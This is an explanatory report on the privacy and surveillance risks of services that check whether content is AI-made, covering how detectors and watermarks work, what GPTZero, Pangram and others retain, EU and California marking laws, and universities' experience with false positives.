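# Privacy and surveillance risks of services that check whether content is AI-made

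## How AI-content checks work and what they record

AI-content checks try to determine whether an AI system or a person produced a text, image, video or recording. The tools, called detectors, range from free web pages to software that universities and publishers build into their own systems. Some estimate the origin of content from its style. Others look for a watermark or signed note that an AI company left in its output, or search a store of everything the company's system has produced. Most detectors run on someone else's computer, so checking a document usually means sending a copy, and the operator usually ends up with a record of the exchange.

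When a teacher pastes a student's essay into the website of GPTZero, whose text detector has more than 2.5 million users by the company's count, the browser sends the text to the company's servers in the United States. If the teacher leaves the heading on the essay, the browser also sends the student's name. Under GPTZero's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company collects the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), browser and device type, country, the page the visitor came from, and information about how and when the visitor uses the service. Account holders also supply a name, an email address and an institution, according to GPTZero's notes on student privacy.

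A program on the server scores the text and sends back a verdict. According to GPTZero, the verdict consists of a label for the whole document (human only, mixed or AI only), a probability for each label, a confidence category, and highlighting on the sentences that look machine-written. The student takes no part in this and may never know about it.

According to GPTZero's *Are you storing data from API calls?*, the company stores text submitted through its website and uses it "in aggregate" to improve the service. It says it does not store text submitted through its API, which lets other software send text to GPTZero directly, unless the customer turns storage on. By default, a school that connects its own software to GPTZero therefore leaves less data with the company than a teacher who uses the website, although both get the same kind of result.

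The checking service may also pass the text to other companies. In its privacy policy, GPTZero names fourteen outside AI providers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud AI and OpenAI, and says it sends them users' input, output and personal information to run its AI products, which include text analysis. Research prototypes can also share text this way. *NotAI.AI* (2026) describes a demonstration detector that shows users the evidence for and against AI authorship. When a user asks for a written explanation, the tool sends the text and the evidence to the user's chosen AI provider through OpenRouter, a broker that connects programs to many AI models. The developers disclose this and advise users to check the provider's policy on how long it keeps content or records.

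How much of this exposure is necessary depends on the method of checking. Brookings, a Washington research institute, counts four main approaches: watermarks, provenance data inside the file, archives of AI output, and classifiers. The teacher used a classifier.

### Classifiers

Classifiers use the statistical style of content to estimate whether it is AI-made, without data from any system that may have generated it. Some measure how predictable the text is to a language model. DetectGPT, an open-source example from 2023, makes small changes to a passage and tests whether the model assigns the original a clearly higher probability than the altered versions, which is usually true of machine-written text. Other classifiers learn the difference from large collections of human and AI writing.

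Whoever runs the classifier has to see the content in readable form. A classifier doesn't rely on secret information about where the text came from, so anyone with the software and a fast enough computer can run one without sending the text to a company. OMG! Ubuntu (2025) reported that Mozilla's detector extension for Firefox ran on several open-source models, and GPTZero claims that some of its competitors just forward the output of free models. In such cases, users upload documents for convenience, since they could run the same models themselves. Companies with proprietary models have a commercial reason to keep them on their own servers. They also have a defensive reason, because a cheat with a private copy could reword an essay repeatedly until it passed.

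Rewording AI-written text works well against classifiers. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues trained a model to paraphrase whole paragraphs and ran AI-written passages through it. DetectGPT's detection rate for text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell from 70.3% to 4.6%, with the false positive rate (the share of human-made items wrongly flagged) held at 1%. The detectors and models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how a commercial classifier performs in 2026, but this vulnerability to paraphrasing explains why researchers turned to methods that rely on the AI company's cooperation.

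Classifiers also give users a reason to upload more text. GPTZero says its results are more accurate for a whole document than for a paragraph, and more accurate for a paragraph than for a sentence. A teacher who submitted only three neutral sentences to protect a student's privacy would therefore get a less reliable result.

### Watermarks and the green-red test

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI system puts in its output and that a matching detector can find. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scheme that most research on text watermarks builds on. The scheme depends on a detection key, a number that the AI company normally keeps secret.

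A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. Before each choice, the watermarking software feeds the key and the preceding token into a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. That output splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. The software then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, and the model chooses as usual. The bonus tips the choice towards green when many words would do, but changes almost nothing when only one word fits, as with "Obama" after "Barack". A reader notices nothing odd, because the split changes from token to token and no word is green everywhere.

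To test a passage, the key holder repeats the colouring for every position and counts how many tokens fell on green. The test does not need the language model at all. It compares the count with what chance would give:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T the total number of tokens, and γ the green share of the vocabulary. The result, z, measures how many standard deviations G lies above the number expected by chance.

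Suppose a passage has 200 words, each one token, and 140 are green. A writer who doesn't know the key picks a green token about half the time, as if tossing a coin, so the expected count is 100. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07, which puts 140 about 5.7 standard deviations above the expected count. Fewer than one in a hundred million unmarked texts would score that high.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the detection threshold at a z-score of 4, which human text reaches by chance about three times in 100,000. A 200-token passage needs just over 128 green tokens to reach it. In experiments at this length, the watermarked model produced 159.5 green tokens on average, and the test detected 98.4% of its output. Most of the passages it missed allowed little choice of words, such as memorised text.

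The score also depends on the length of the text. If 70% of the tokens are green, a 50-token excerpt has 35 green tokens, 10 more than expected by chance, and scores 2.8. A 100-token excerpt scores 4, and a 200-token excerpt scores 5.7, as in the example. The result for the same writing goes from inconclusive to near certain only because the person checking submitted more of it.

Someone without the key could try to check the same 200 words by guessing a key and colouring the tokens with it, but a wrong key splits the vocabulary in an unrelated way at every position. Each token then has an even chance of being green, so the count comes out near 100 and the score near zero, as it would for a human essay. The surplus of 40 appears only when the tokens are coloured with the secret key. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that a keyed watermark "conveys nothing to a party that does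 not hold the key".

If an AI company published its key, anybody could run the test at home. Kirchenbauer and colleagues allow for such a public mode, but their arithmetic shows that it would make an attacker's edits roughly twice as effective against the watermark. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, all green, an attacker who can see the colours and changes 200 tokens can create up to 400 red ones, because each change also reshuffles the colours for the next token. The score then drops to 6.3. An attacker who changes 200 tokens blindly creates about 200 red ones, which leaves a score of about 19. A public key also lets a malicious person write a text full of green words and pass it off as the AI's.

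Companies keep the watermark key, so users have to send the text to the company to have it checked. Luan and colleagues report that Google had placed its SynthID watermark in over ten billion pieces of content, and that users check an item by uploading it to a portal that Google runs. Some schemes avoid this by using one key for marking and a separate, public key for checking, though they often need hundreds of tokens to carry the mark. Luan and colleagues propose a blind check, in which the service helps compute the result without being able to read the content. In the ordinary arrangement, the company whose AI may have written the text also reads it, learns that somebody suspects it is AI-made, and reports a verdict that the user cannot recompute.

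### Archives and Content Credentials

An AI company can also check content without statistics by storing every passage its model generates, as in the archive method of Krishna and colleagues. To check a text, a user submits it to the provider, which compares it with every stored passage and labels it AI-made if the closest match meets a similarity cut-off that the provider chooses. The comparison is based on meaning or shared vocabulary, so a paraphrase still tends to match its original. With 15 million passages in the archive, the method caught 97.3% of paraphrases in a collection based on Project Gutenberg books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia, again at a false positive rate of 1%.

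A provider that identifies AI text by comparing it with stored outputs can recognise only the outputs it has kept, so accuracy depends on keeping everything the AI wrote for every user. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a month of ChatGPT's answers would come to about a trillion tokens, or five terabytes, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk. Storage is cheap enough that its cost doesn't limit retention. Storing only numerical summaries of each passage's meaning, to protect users, would probably make the checks less accurate. In one test, comparing vocabulary caught 97.8% of the most heavily reworded GPT-2 answers, while comparing numerical summaries caught 87.7%. Krishna and colleagues also suggest searching prompts joined to outputs, to catch users who have an essay written in short pieces. The archive would then hold what people typed as well as what the AI replied.

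The people whose words are in that archive only used a chatbot and did not ask for any check, yet each query to the detector searches what they left there. Somebody who suspects that a colleague drafted a complaint with the AI's help could submit a paragraph of similar content and see whether the detector reports a match. Because the method tolerates paraphrase, they would not need the original wording. They would need more than a vague guess, because the detector found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases with queries of 20 tokens and became dependable only at about 50. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest that providers admit only trusted users, such as teachers, return only a yes or no, limit the number of queries from each IP address, and add differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any output can reveal about one person or one text. They tested none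 of these protections. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, also lists privacy as an open question for the method and confirms that only the model's owner can run it.

An archive or a watermark key covers only one company's models, so a teacher who doesn't know which chatbot a student might have used would have to send the essay to every provider, and each would see it. Neither method covers models that people download and run themselves, because the user can leave out the watermark and no provider sees the output to archive it.

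Reading Content Credentials requires far less disclosure. These are signed data attached to a file under C2PA, an open technical standard, and they record how the file was made and edited. OpenAI notes that camera manufacturers and news organisations are adopting the standard too, so the credentials can support a photograph's authenticity as well as disclose that an image is synthetic. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the signer's public certificate can confirm that the record is intact. The reader needs no secret or archive, so the whole check can run on the reader's own computer and no one else has to see the file.

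The drawback of Content Credentials is that a screenshot loses them, because the data is stored alongside the picture and isn't part of it. AI companies therefore pair the credentials with a watermark, but checking the watermark again requires uploading the file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced a public tool that checks images for both Content Credentials and SynthID watermarks. OpenAI added audio and a developer API in July 2026, and in October it announced that it was expanding the work to text in the European Union to comply with the EU's AI Act. People can read the credentials without OpenAI's help, but they need it if their file has lost them.

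### Four kinds of record

Any of these checks can leave four kinds of record, and a service may delete one but keep another. The first is the content itself, such as an essay, image or recording. The second is the query log, which records who submitted what, when, and with what result. The log may identify the submitter only by an account number or IP address, and the content only by a file number. The third is the result, which can also be kept outside the log, in a teacher's inbox or a school's files. The fourth is the link between a named person and the account, address or document.

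Submitted text can do harm if the wrong person reads it, even without a log or account name attached. A personal essay may describe an illness in the family, and a draft contract may reveal a price. Text can be exposed through legal disclosure as well as theft. GPTZero reserves the right to disclose information to law enforcement, to regulators or as evidence in litigation, and *Pangram's Commitment to Data Privacy* (Emi, 2025) also allows disclosure in response to legal demands on Pangram, a competing detector.

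A query log can be revealing even without the documents themselves. If a log showed a burst of uploads from a newspaper's network on the evening before a big story, anyone reading the log would learn that the paper had obtained material, when it got it, and that it doubted the material was real. GPTZero describes the technical data it gathers as information that "does not reveal your specific identity". That is true of an IP address alone, but much less true once somebody can match the address to the records of the employer or internet provider that assigned it.

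The result is the record most likely to outlast the others, since the service cannot recall it once emailed. It is also sometimes wrong. According to GPTZero, its detector correctly labels 99.1% of human articles when it reports high confidence, so it mislabels about nine in every thousand. The company says educators should not use its results to punish students, but it advises those who get a positive result to look for a long-term pattern of AI use in the student's work. That is a sensible protection against a single false alarm, but it also gives the school a reason to keep every past result, including false ones.

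How the fourth record is created depends on how a document reaches the service. Pangram's *Data Privacy* says that its dashboard and browser extension store submitted text so that users can see their history, while its connections to course software also store metadata that matches each submission to an individual student. Even without the essays or verdicts, a list of students whose work was checked can mark them as suspects if teachers check only the essays that worry them. If the school checks everybody, the list shows little more than enrolment.

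### What the services publish

The table covers three text detectors and the University at Buffalo's DeepFake-o-meter, which checks images, video and audio. A team at the university built it for the public and for research. Its front page, University at Buffalo's *DeepFake-o-meter*, still had new notices in January 2026 and asks visitors to log in before testing a file. Mozilla's detector has closed. Neowin's *Mozilla shuts down even more Firefox services you might still be using* (2025) quoted the company's notice that the detector would stop working on June 26, 2025, and Mozilla's *Forum Response* gave July 1 as the end of Fakespot, the product line it belonged to.

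| Service | Operating? | How long it keeps content | Use for training or improvement | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | Yes | Stores website text; stores API text only if the customer opts in | Uses website text "in aggregate" to improve the service | On request; personal information goes within three months of the account's end |
| Emi, for Pangram | Yes | Until the user deletes it or closes the account | None of any kind | From the user's history at any time; within 30 days of closure |
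| University at Buffalo, for DeepFake-o-meter | Yes | No period on the front page or in the 2024 announcement | Only if the uploader agrees to share the file with researchers | No terms on the front page or in the 2024 announcement |
| Mozilla, for Deepfake Detector | No, closed June 2025 | No period; received text "solely" to evaluate it and return a result | Listed none for the text; used technical data to improve the service | On request, while it ran |

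The DeepFake-o-Meter site asks before each upload whether the user will share the file with researchers, according to University at Buffalo's *UB's DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024). Siwei Lyu, who leads the project, wants these files because detectors need training on fakes that are in circulation. The site received over 6,300 submissions in roughly its first ten months. Mozilla promised in its *Deepfake Detector Privacy Notice* (2025) that the text being checked "stays within Mozilla", though it hosted parts of the service on Google's cloud.

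Other services' terms can be much looser. Quetext, another text-checking service, lists training and fine-tuning its AI systems among its uses of user data. It also reserves the right to license datasets to outside companies after removing identifying details or replacing them with codes. Turnitin, the plagiarism-checking company, keeps student papers under a licence in its user terms. Two detectors can look alike on screen even though one never trains on submitted essays and the other may license out data derived from them.

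Pangram's commitments are the clearest of the group. GPTZero's three-month retention limit starts when a user's account ends, but its website invites visitors to paste in text without first telling them to sign up. For visitors without an account, the limit never starts, so only the policy's general rule applies: the company keeps personal information for as long as its purposes require.

### What outsiders cannot check

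A technically minded user can watch what a browser sends to a detector, but cannot inspect the machines that process it afterward and has to rely on the promises in the published terms. Deletion is the clearest example. When Pangram removes an essay from a user's history, the essay disappears from the list whether or not a copy remains in a backup. GPTZero acknowledges that it may be unable to delete data held in backup archives, and promises to isolate that data until it can be deleted.

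Whether a service trains on users' submissions is nearly as hard to verify. GPTZero uses website submissions to "improve the service", which could mean anything from measuring error rates to training the next version of the classifier. GPTZero's *What data did you train your model on?* (2025) describes the data only as millions of documents from many kinds of writing, without stating whether they include users' submissions. Pangram names some of its training sources, including Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, and offers to provide the datasets and their licences on request. Outsiders can examine that material, but it cannot prove that Pangram used no other data.

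A company's own statements do not always agree either. GPTZero (2025) says in a help page that it keeps a copy of submitted text but never shows it to a third party. Eight months later, the company said in its privacy policy that it sends user input to outside AI providers. Most likely, GPTZero was addressing customers' worry that an essay will turn up in someone else's plagiarism search, and does not count contractors working on its instructions as third parties in that sense. Alternatively, the detector may run in-house, with only other features using the outside firms. A teacher cannot tell which is true of a given essay.

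Audits reduce the uncertainty somewhat. Pangram and GPTZero both report passing SOC 2 Type II, in which an independent auditor tests a company's security controls over a period of months. The outside check makes this better evidence than a privacy notice, but the auditor tests whether the controls work as the company describes them and does not trace individual essays from upload to deletion. Pangram shares its report only on request.

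Users of a service that has shut down have the least information about what happens to their data. Mozilla's detector received text, log files and usage data until it closed in June 2025. The shutdown notice reproduced by Neowin did not mention what would happen to the data, and the privacy notice had set no retention period.

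## The case for routine checking

Supporters of routine checking think unchecked AI content does more harm than the checks do. State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's law on marking AI content, argues that the difficulty of telling human from machine-made material worsens "disinformation, harassment, and fraud". His argument appears in *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, says Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read.

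These lawmakers also want ordinary people to be able to run the checks. Voters and consumers "deserve better tools", Becker says in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026). Someone who gets a strange voice message from a relative may have minutes to decide whether to send money, and a forensic laboratory can't answer in that time.

Detector makers have their own reason to want regular checks. GPTZero tells teachers to look for a long-term pattern of AI use, which they can find only by checking the same student's work repeatedly.

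### Evidence from universities

The most recent evidence on qualifications is joint research published in November 2026 by England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, and Advance HE, a charity that works with universities. It drew on the views of 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions, according to *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026), which relays the BBC's report. The researchers found that "a significant proportion" of assessments are unsupervised and that students can complete many of them "to a high standard using AI tools" with little engagement, sometimes in minutes. They also found it "frequently possible" for students to use AI in ways that nobody can reliably detect.

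In *Making AI work for students*, the two organisations' own account, Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) report that students felt pressure to use AI even when they doubted it would help them learn, because it saved time or looked like the surest route to a good grade. Many students were frustrated that their universities did not seem able to tell human work from AI work. Fleming and Harrison-Graves also cite a survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 94% of students used generative AI in completing assessed work.

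None of these numbers measures cheating. The 94% could include both students who asked a chatbot to explain a theorem and students who handed in an essay it wrote. The joint research collected opinions from fewer than three people per institution on average, so it shows that the weakness exists in many places but not how many students exploit it.

Even a modest amount of undetected cheating could hurt honest students, because employers can't tell whose degree to believe. Goldbach makes this argument, warning that if employers stop trusting degrees, "the students who worked honestly lose the most". Goldbach nevertheless rejects the usual remedy, AI detectors, as unreliable, and founded a company that sells tools for documenting how students write.

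The research gives limited support to that remedy. If students can often use AI undetected, running a classifier over every essay will miss many of them. The Guardian summarised the regulator's advice as a return to traditional exams and in-person presentations. *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* (Rust, 2026) disputes that reading, arguing that universities can protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework. Neither reading of the advice relies on detectors. Those who still want checks therefore have a good reason to ask AI companies to mark their output.

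### Evidence of fraud, abuse and political deception

For harm outside education, the California committee's briefing relies mostly on cases from 2023 and 2024. In the most costly case, a multinational company lost $25.6 million after scammers in Hong Kong staged a video call in which everyone except the victim was fake, including the chief financial officer. Websites that turn photographs of clothed people into nude images had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. In a survey that year by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, 40% of students knew of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) circulating at their school. Becker's office adds that scams such as voice cloning and phishing cost Americans more than $1 billion a year, though scammers impersonated relatives and banks long before AI.

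The cases show serious harm, but a public detector would have helped in only some of them. The employee in Hong Kong was on a live call and had no file to upload. Teenagers who share a fake nude of a classmate often know it is fake, and the image humiliates her anyway. The case best suited to a detector is an audio recording in which a candidate seemed to boast of rigging the vote, which spread in Slovakia days before the 2023 election. Voters and journalists had the file and some time to check it. The candidate lost, although the committee offers no evidence that the recording decided the result.

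Even then, a tool that looks for an AI company's mark would have found nothing if the forger's software left none. Becker's office concedes that transparency alone "cannot prevent election misinformation or fraud" and presents the law as one more aid for voters and journalists.

### The European duty to mark and detect

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-made. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost and the state of the art. Article 50(4) requires organisations that use AI to disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Publishers are exempt from the text rule if a person has reviewed the text and someone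 holds editorial responsibility.

These duties took effect on August 2, 2026, and the grace period for systems already on the market ended on December 2. Under Article 99 of the Act, breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies. In practice the rules reach beyond Europe. Anthropic watermarks text from its newer Claude models for users everywhere, according to the United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*.

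Article 50(2) does not tell companies how to comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by independent experts, provides the details. Signing it is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had done so by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while other companies have to persuade national authorities that their own methods are good enough.

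Signatories normally mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata, such as Content Credentials, and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark. Signatories must also offer a detection tool, generally free of charge, according to the law firm PLMJ.

Luan and colleagues point out that a duty to make watermarked content detectable is in practice a duty to run a service that answers queries. The law therefore sets up the arrangement that raises the privacy problem, in which people send files to the company that may have generated them.

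The Code promises public access to detectors, but a company may restrict its text detector to verified expert users because watermarks in plain text may be less reliable. A teacher with a suspicious essay may therefore not get access to a detector, even though a parent can expect a free tool for checking a suspicious photograph.

The privacy rules in the Code's marking section mainly protect the person who made the content. The Code encourages companies that add richer metadata to leave out anything "privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive". If such information is strictly necessary, or a user asks for it, the company must follow EU data protection law, and the Code encourages storing the information apart from the AI label. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that signatories must meet privacy and security requirements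 for optional forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI other than marks.

Article 50(2) does not limit what the operator of a detection tool may collect from its users. The EU's general data protection law protects them, and it lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it for their purpose.

A feature of the Code could add to the records that a check leaves behind. PLMJ notes that tools may let users export a signed result with a hash, an identifier and a timestamp. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and anyone with an identical copy can compute the same one. The export helps a user prove what the tool reported, but if the wrong person obtains it, it also shows that somebody checked that file and when.

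### California's free public tool

California's law covers a narrower range of content than the EU's but is more explicit about privacy. Lawmakers passed the AI Transparency Act in 2024. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the Act's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for online platforms. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which rewrote much of the Act with immediate effect. The non-profit newsroom CalMatters (2026) publishes the text of SB 1000.

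The Act originally covered only companies whose AI systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the duty now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. Makers of video games without user-generated content are exempt, as are systems designed mainly as assistive technology for disabled people, though only until 2029.

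Each company must offer a free public tool that lets people check whether its own system created or altered an image, video or audio file. Users must be able to upload the file or give a link, and other software must be able to call the tool directly. A company can instead send users to another firm's tool if that tool meets the same rules. It may reasonably restrict access to protect its AI system or stop malicious use. The duty does not cover text, so the Act does not give teachers a right to have essays checked.

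SB 1000 also changed the tool's name from "AI detection tool" to "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool checks for the hidden marks that the Act requires companies to add, and does not have to determine whether unmarked files are AI-made. The marks must include the company, the system and its version, the time of creation, and a unique identifier.

A company that breaks the Act owes $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A year without a working tool would cost $1.825 million, a small sum for the largest AI companies but a serious one for a start-up. Only the state's Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for the penalty. From January 1, 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users will also have to let people inspect the origin data in the content they see.

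### What California lets companies keep

Descriptions of the Act written before October 2026 usually give its original privacy clause, which is no longer in force. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) contains the older wording. The table compares that wording with the current text.

| What the company might keep | August 2 to September 30, 2026 | Since September 30, 2026 |
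|---|---|---|
| Personal information about the person checking | No collecting or keeping, except contact details of people who gave feedback and agreed to a reply | No collecting, using, keeping, selling or sharing beyond what is "strictly necessary" to comply with the Act, except to contact people who opt in |
| Personal information in the file | No keeping of origin data that could identify someone | The same "strictly necessary" limit, for any personal information in the file |
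| The file itself | No keeping it longer than necessary to comply | No separate limit |

Companies also may not require people to provide more personal information than is strictly necessary before they can use the tool. The tool may not display personal information it finds in a file unless the person concerned has clearly agreed after being warned that nobody can remove the information from copies already in circulation.

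*California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, correctly describes the new restrictions on personal information as broader. They now cover using, selling and sharing it, as well as any personal information inside the file. But the explicit limit on keeping the file is gone. If a designer uploaded a picture of an unreleased product with nobody in it, the company had to delete the picture under the old wording once it no longer needed it. Now the picture is protected only if it counts as personal information.

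California's Civil Code defines personal information to include IP addresses and other data that someone could reasonably link to a person, so a picture stored beside the uploader's IP address probably qualifies. A company that removed the address could argue that it may keep the picture. The clause's phrase "strictly necessary" is also open to argument, since a company might claim that it needs some logs to stop misuse of the tool. The clause is two months old, and its limits are still uncertain.

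None of these limits apply to a company whose only product is a classifier, unless it runs the tool on an AI company's behalf. People who paste essays into such a service rely on other privacy laws and the service's terms for protection.

### How supporters answer privacy worries

Detector companies and their customers answer privacy worries mainly with contracts, short retention periods and security audits. In a contract, a school can forbid the company from training on its students' essays, set a date for deletion and claim damages if the company breaks the terms. A teacher who uses a free web page has only the company's standard terms.

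Short retention periods limit how much a thief could steal or a court could order a service to hand over. A service that receives 1,000 essays a day holds about 30,000 at any time if it deletes each one after 30 days, and more than a million if it keeps them for three years. Outside audits, such as the SOC 2 reports that GPTZero and Pangram cite, add some assurance that a company's security works.

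Once a file leaves the user's computer, all of these protections depend at least partly on trust. A contract deters a company only if the customer might discover a breach, and a school can't search the company's servers to check that an essay was deleted. The audit lets the school rely less on the company's word, but the school then has to trust the auditor.

Some of California's rules are easier to verify than others. Anyone can see whether a tool is free or requires a phone number. A user can test whether it reveals names by uploading a picture with an invented name in its metadata and reading the result. The Attorney General could investigate whether the company deleted the picture, but would probably need a leak or a complaint from an employee to know where to look.

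Users also have to trust the verdict. Luan and colleagues assume in their protocol that the detection service may cheat, since it may have an interest in the outcome. If a bank asks an AI company whether its model wrote a fraudulent letter, the company has a reason to want the answer to be no. Deleting the letter promptly would protect the bank's privacy but would not help the bank check the answer.

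## The case against routine checking

Opponents of routine checking worry most about people who did nothing wrong. A school that scans every essay for AI writing also sends the detector the work of honest students, who are usually the majority. *AI Detectors in College Classrooms* (Sharkey, 2026) describes colleges linking Turnitin and Pangram to Canvas, the course software many students use to hand in work, so that the detector scans submissions automatically. Sharkey, a college teacher, responds with a student's words, "That's too much," and argues that students should be able to discuss hard choices about AI without feeling like "potential offenders". According to Boise State's *AI Detection Tools and Position Statement*, detectors "may foster a culture of distrust", and a Boise State committee advises individual teachers not to police students with them.

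Students cannot easily refuse AI checks. When the detector is built into the course software, a student who needs the grade has to submit the essay to the detection company too. Some universities formally let students refuse. According to the University of Minnesota's *What Faculty Should Know About GenAI Detectors*, staff may not share student work with outside companies without the student's explicit written consent. But the person asking for consent may also mark the essay, and a student could reasonably fear that refusing would look like admitting to using AI.

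Checking may also change what students write. Sharkey fears that students who think their teacher wants to catch them will stop asking what they learned and start asking "Will this look suspicious?" Sharkey bases this fear on classroom experience and doesn't measure how many students write differently.

A detector's verdict can itself harm students. At Washington State University, Turnitin's detector reported only to the instructor, so students had no chance to raise a problem first. A false verdict in a school's files is a false record about a named person. Minnesota's teaching advisers say an accusation can cause stress, disrupt financial aid or graduation, and damage trust. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black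 teenagers reported this about twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Some of those accusations may have come from a teacher's hunch, without any software.

Accuracy matters to privacy because uploading an essay exposes it even if the verdict is wrong, and that exposure is hard to justify if the verdict is unreliable. Collins (2026), in *Moral Lessons From the Demoralized*, complains that a recent article on professors as judges of AI cheating leaves out the question of "what the evidence we act on is worth".

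### A worked example from Washington State

Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), the vice provost tells instructors that the software analysed 148,547 assessments in autumn 2024. Davis writes that Turnitin claims a false positive rate of 1–2%, which others dispute, and calculates that even at 1% the detector probably flagged almost 1,485 human-written assessments.

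That estimate is slightly high, because a false positive rate applies only to human-written work, and some of the assessments were presumably AI-written. It also doesn't tell an instructor how far to trust any particular flag. That depends on the base rate, the share of the checked work that really is AI-written. If b is the base rate, f the false positive rate and d the share of AI-written work that the detector catches, then:

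share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db]

Nobody knows the base rate at Washington State, but surveys give a rough idea. The Higher Education Policy Institute found that the share of UK undergraduates who put AI text straight into their submissions rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026 (cited in Do, 2026, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*). The share of assignments is probably lower, because a student who did this once may have written everything else. A study in *Science* put AI cheating at 9% in spring 2024 (cited in Kumar, 2026, *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It*). The table applies three possible base rates to Washington State's 148,547 assessments, assuming the detector catches 90% of AI-written work and wrongly flags 1% of human work.

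| Base rate | AI-written work caught | Human work wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,337 | 1,471 | 52% |
| 3% | 4,011 | 1,441 | 26% |
| 12% | 16,043 | 1,307 | 8% |

If 1% of submissions are AI-written, more than half of the detector's flags would be wrong. If 12% are, only about one in thirteen flags would be wrong, but the detector would flag nearly as many honest students.

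People easily confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a flag is wrong. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the organiser of a romance-book community takes Pangram's advertised false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has only that chance of being human-written. If one text in 1,000 were AI-written and Pangram caught all the AI-written texts, about one flag in eleven would be wrong at that rate.

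Routine checking also repeats the risk for each student. If each honest assignment has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged and the errors are independent, a student who hands in 40 has a 33% chance of being flagged at least once. If a particular writing style triggers the detector, the errors will fall mostly on the same few students. GPTZero's advice to look for a long-term pattern would then count against them.

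Davis also reports that 33% of the university's hearing-board cases on alleged AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser's only evidence was a detector result. Some of those students may have used AI, so this figure is not an error rate. But they all went through a misconduct case over a score that the university did not accept as proof.

In the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, some instructors who opposed the cancellation point out that the university already prohibited accusations based on a detector alone. They treated a flag as a reason to look closer, for example by comparing the essay with the student's earlier writing. They also asked for the data behind the claim that students were distressed. The published response mentions complaints to the university's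 conduct office but gives no figures.

Their argument is sound for careful instructors, but the hearing cases suggest that not everyone was careful. Kumar gives an example of a flag that led to better evidence. A student accused of using AI sent Kumar a ChatGPT conversation containing a supposed first draft, which Pangram rated as entirely AI-written. According to the log, the student had started the conversation only after the accusation.

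An honest student whose work is wrongly flagged as AI-made may have to defend it by handing over drafts, a document's revision history or private conversations with a chatbot. A detector with many false positives therefore intrudes on innocent people's privacy more than the original upload did.

### Universities that turned detectors off

Davis names six other large universities that have banned Turnitin's detector in misconduct cases, including UC Berkeley, Michigan State and the University of Washington. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) collects statements from several more. Yale's teaching centre does not endorse detection software and has disabled Turnitin's version. The University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to offer its staff a detector. Cornell says detection technologies are "unlikely" to provide a workable solution.

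Inaccuracy is the most common reason given against routine checking. Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023 after calculating that a 1% error rate on 75,000 papers a year would mean about 750 false flags. Boise State's committee cites both false positives and false negatives. *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) reports what nine South African universities said about their policies. Some had stopped using detectors, one had never adopted them, and many refused to treat a score as conclusive evidence of misconduct.

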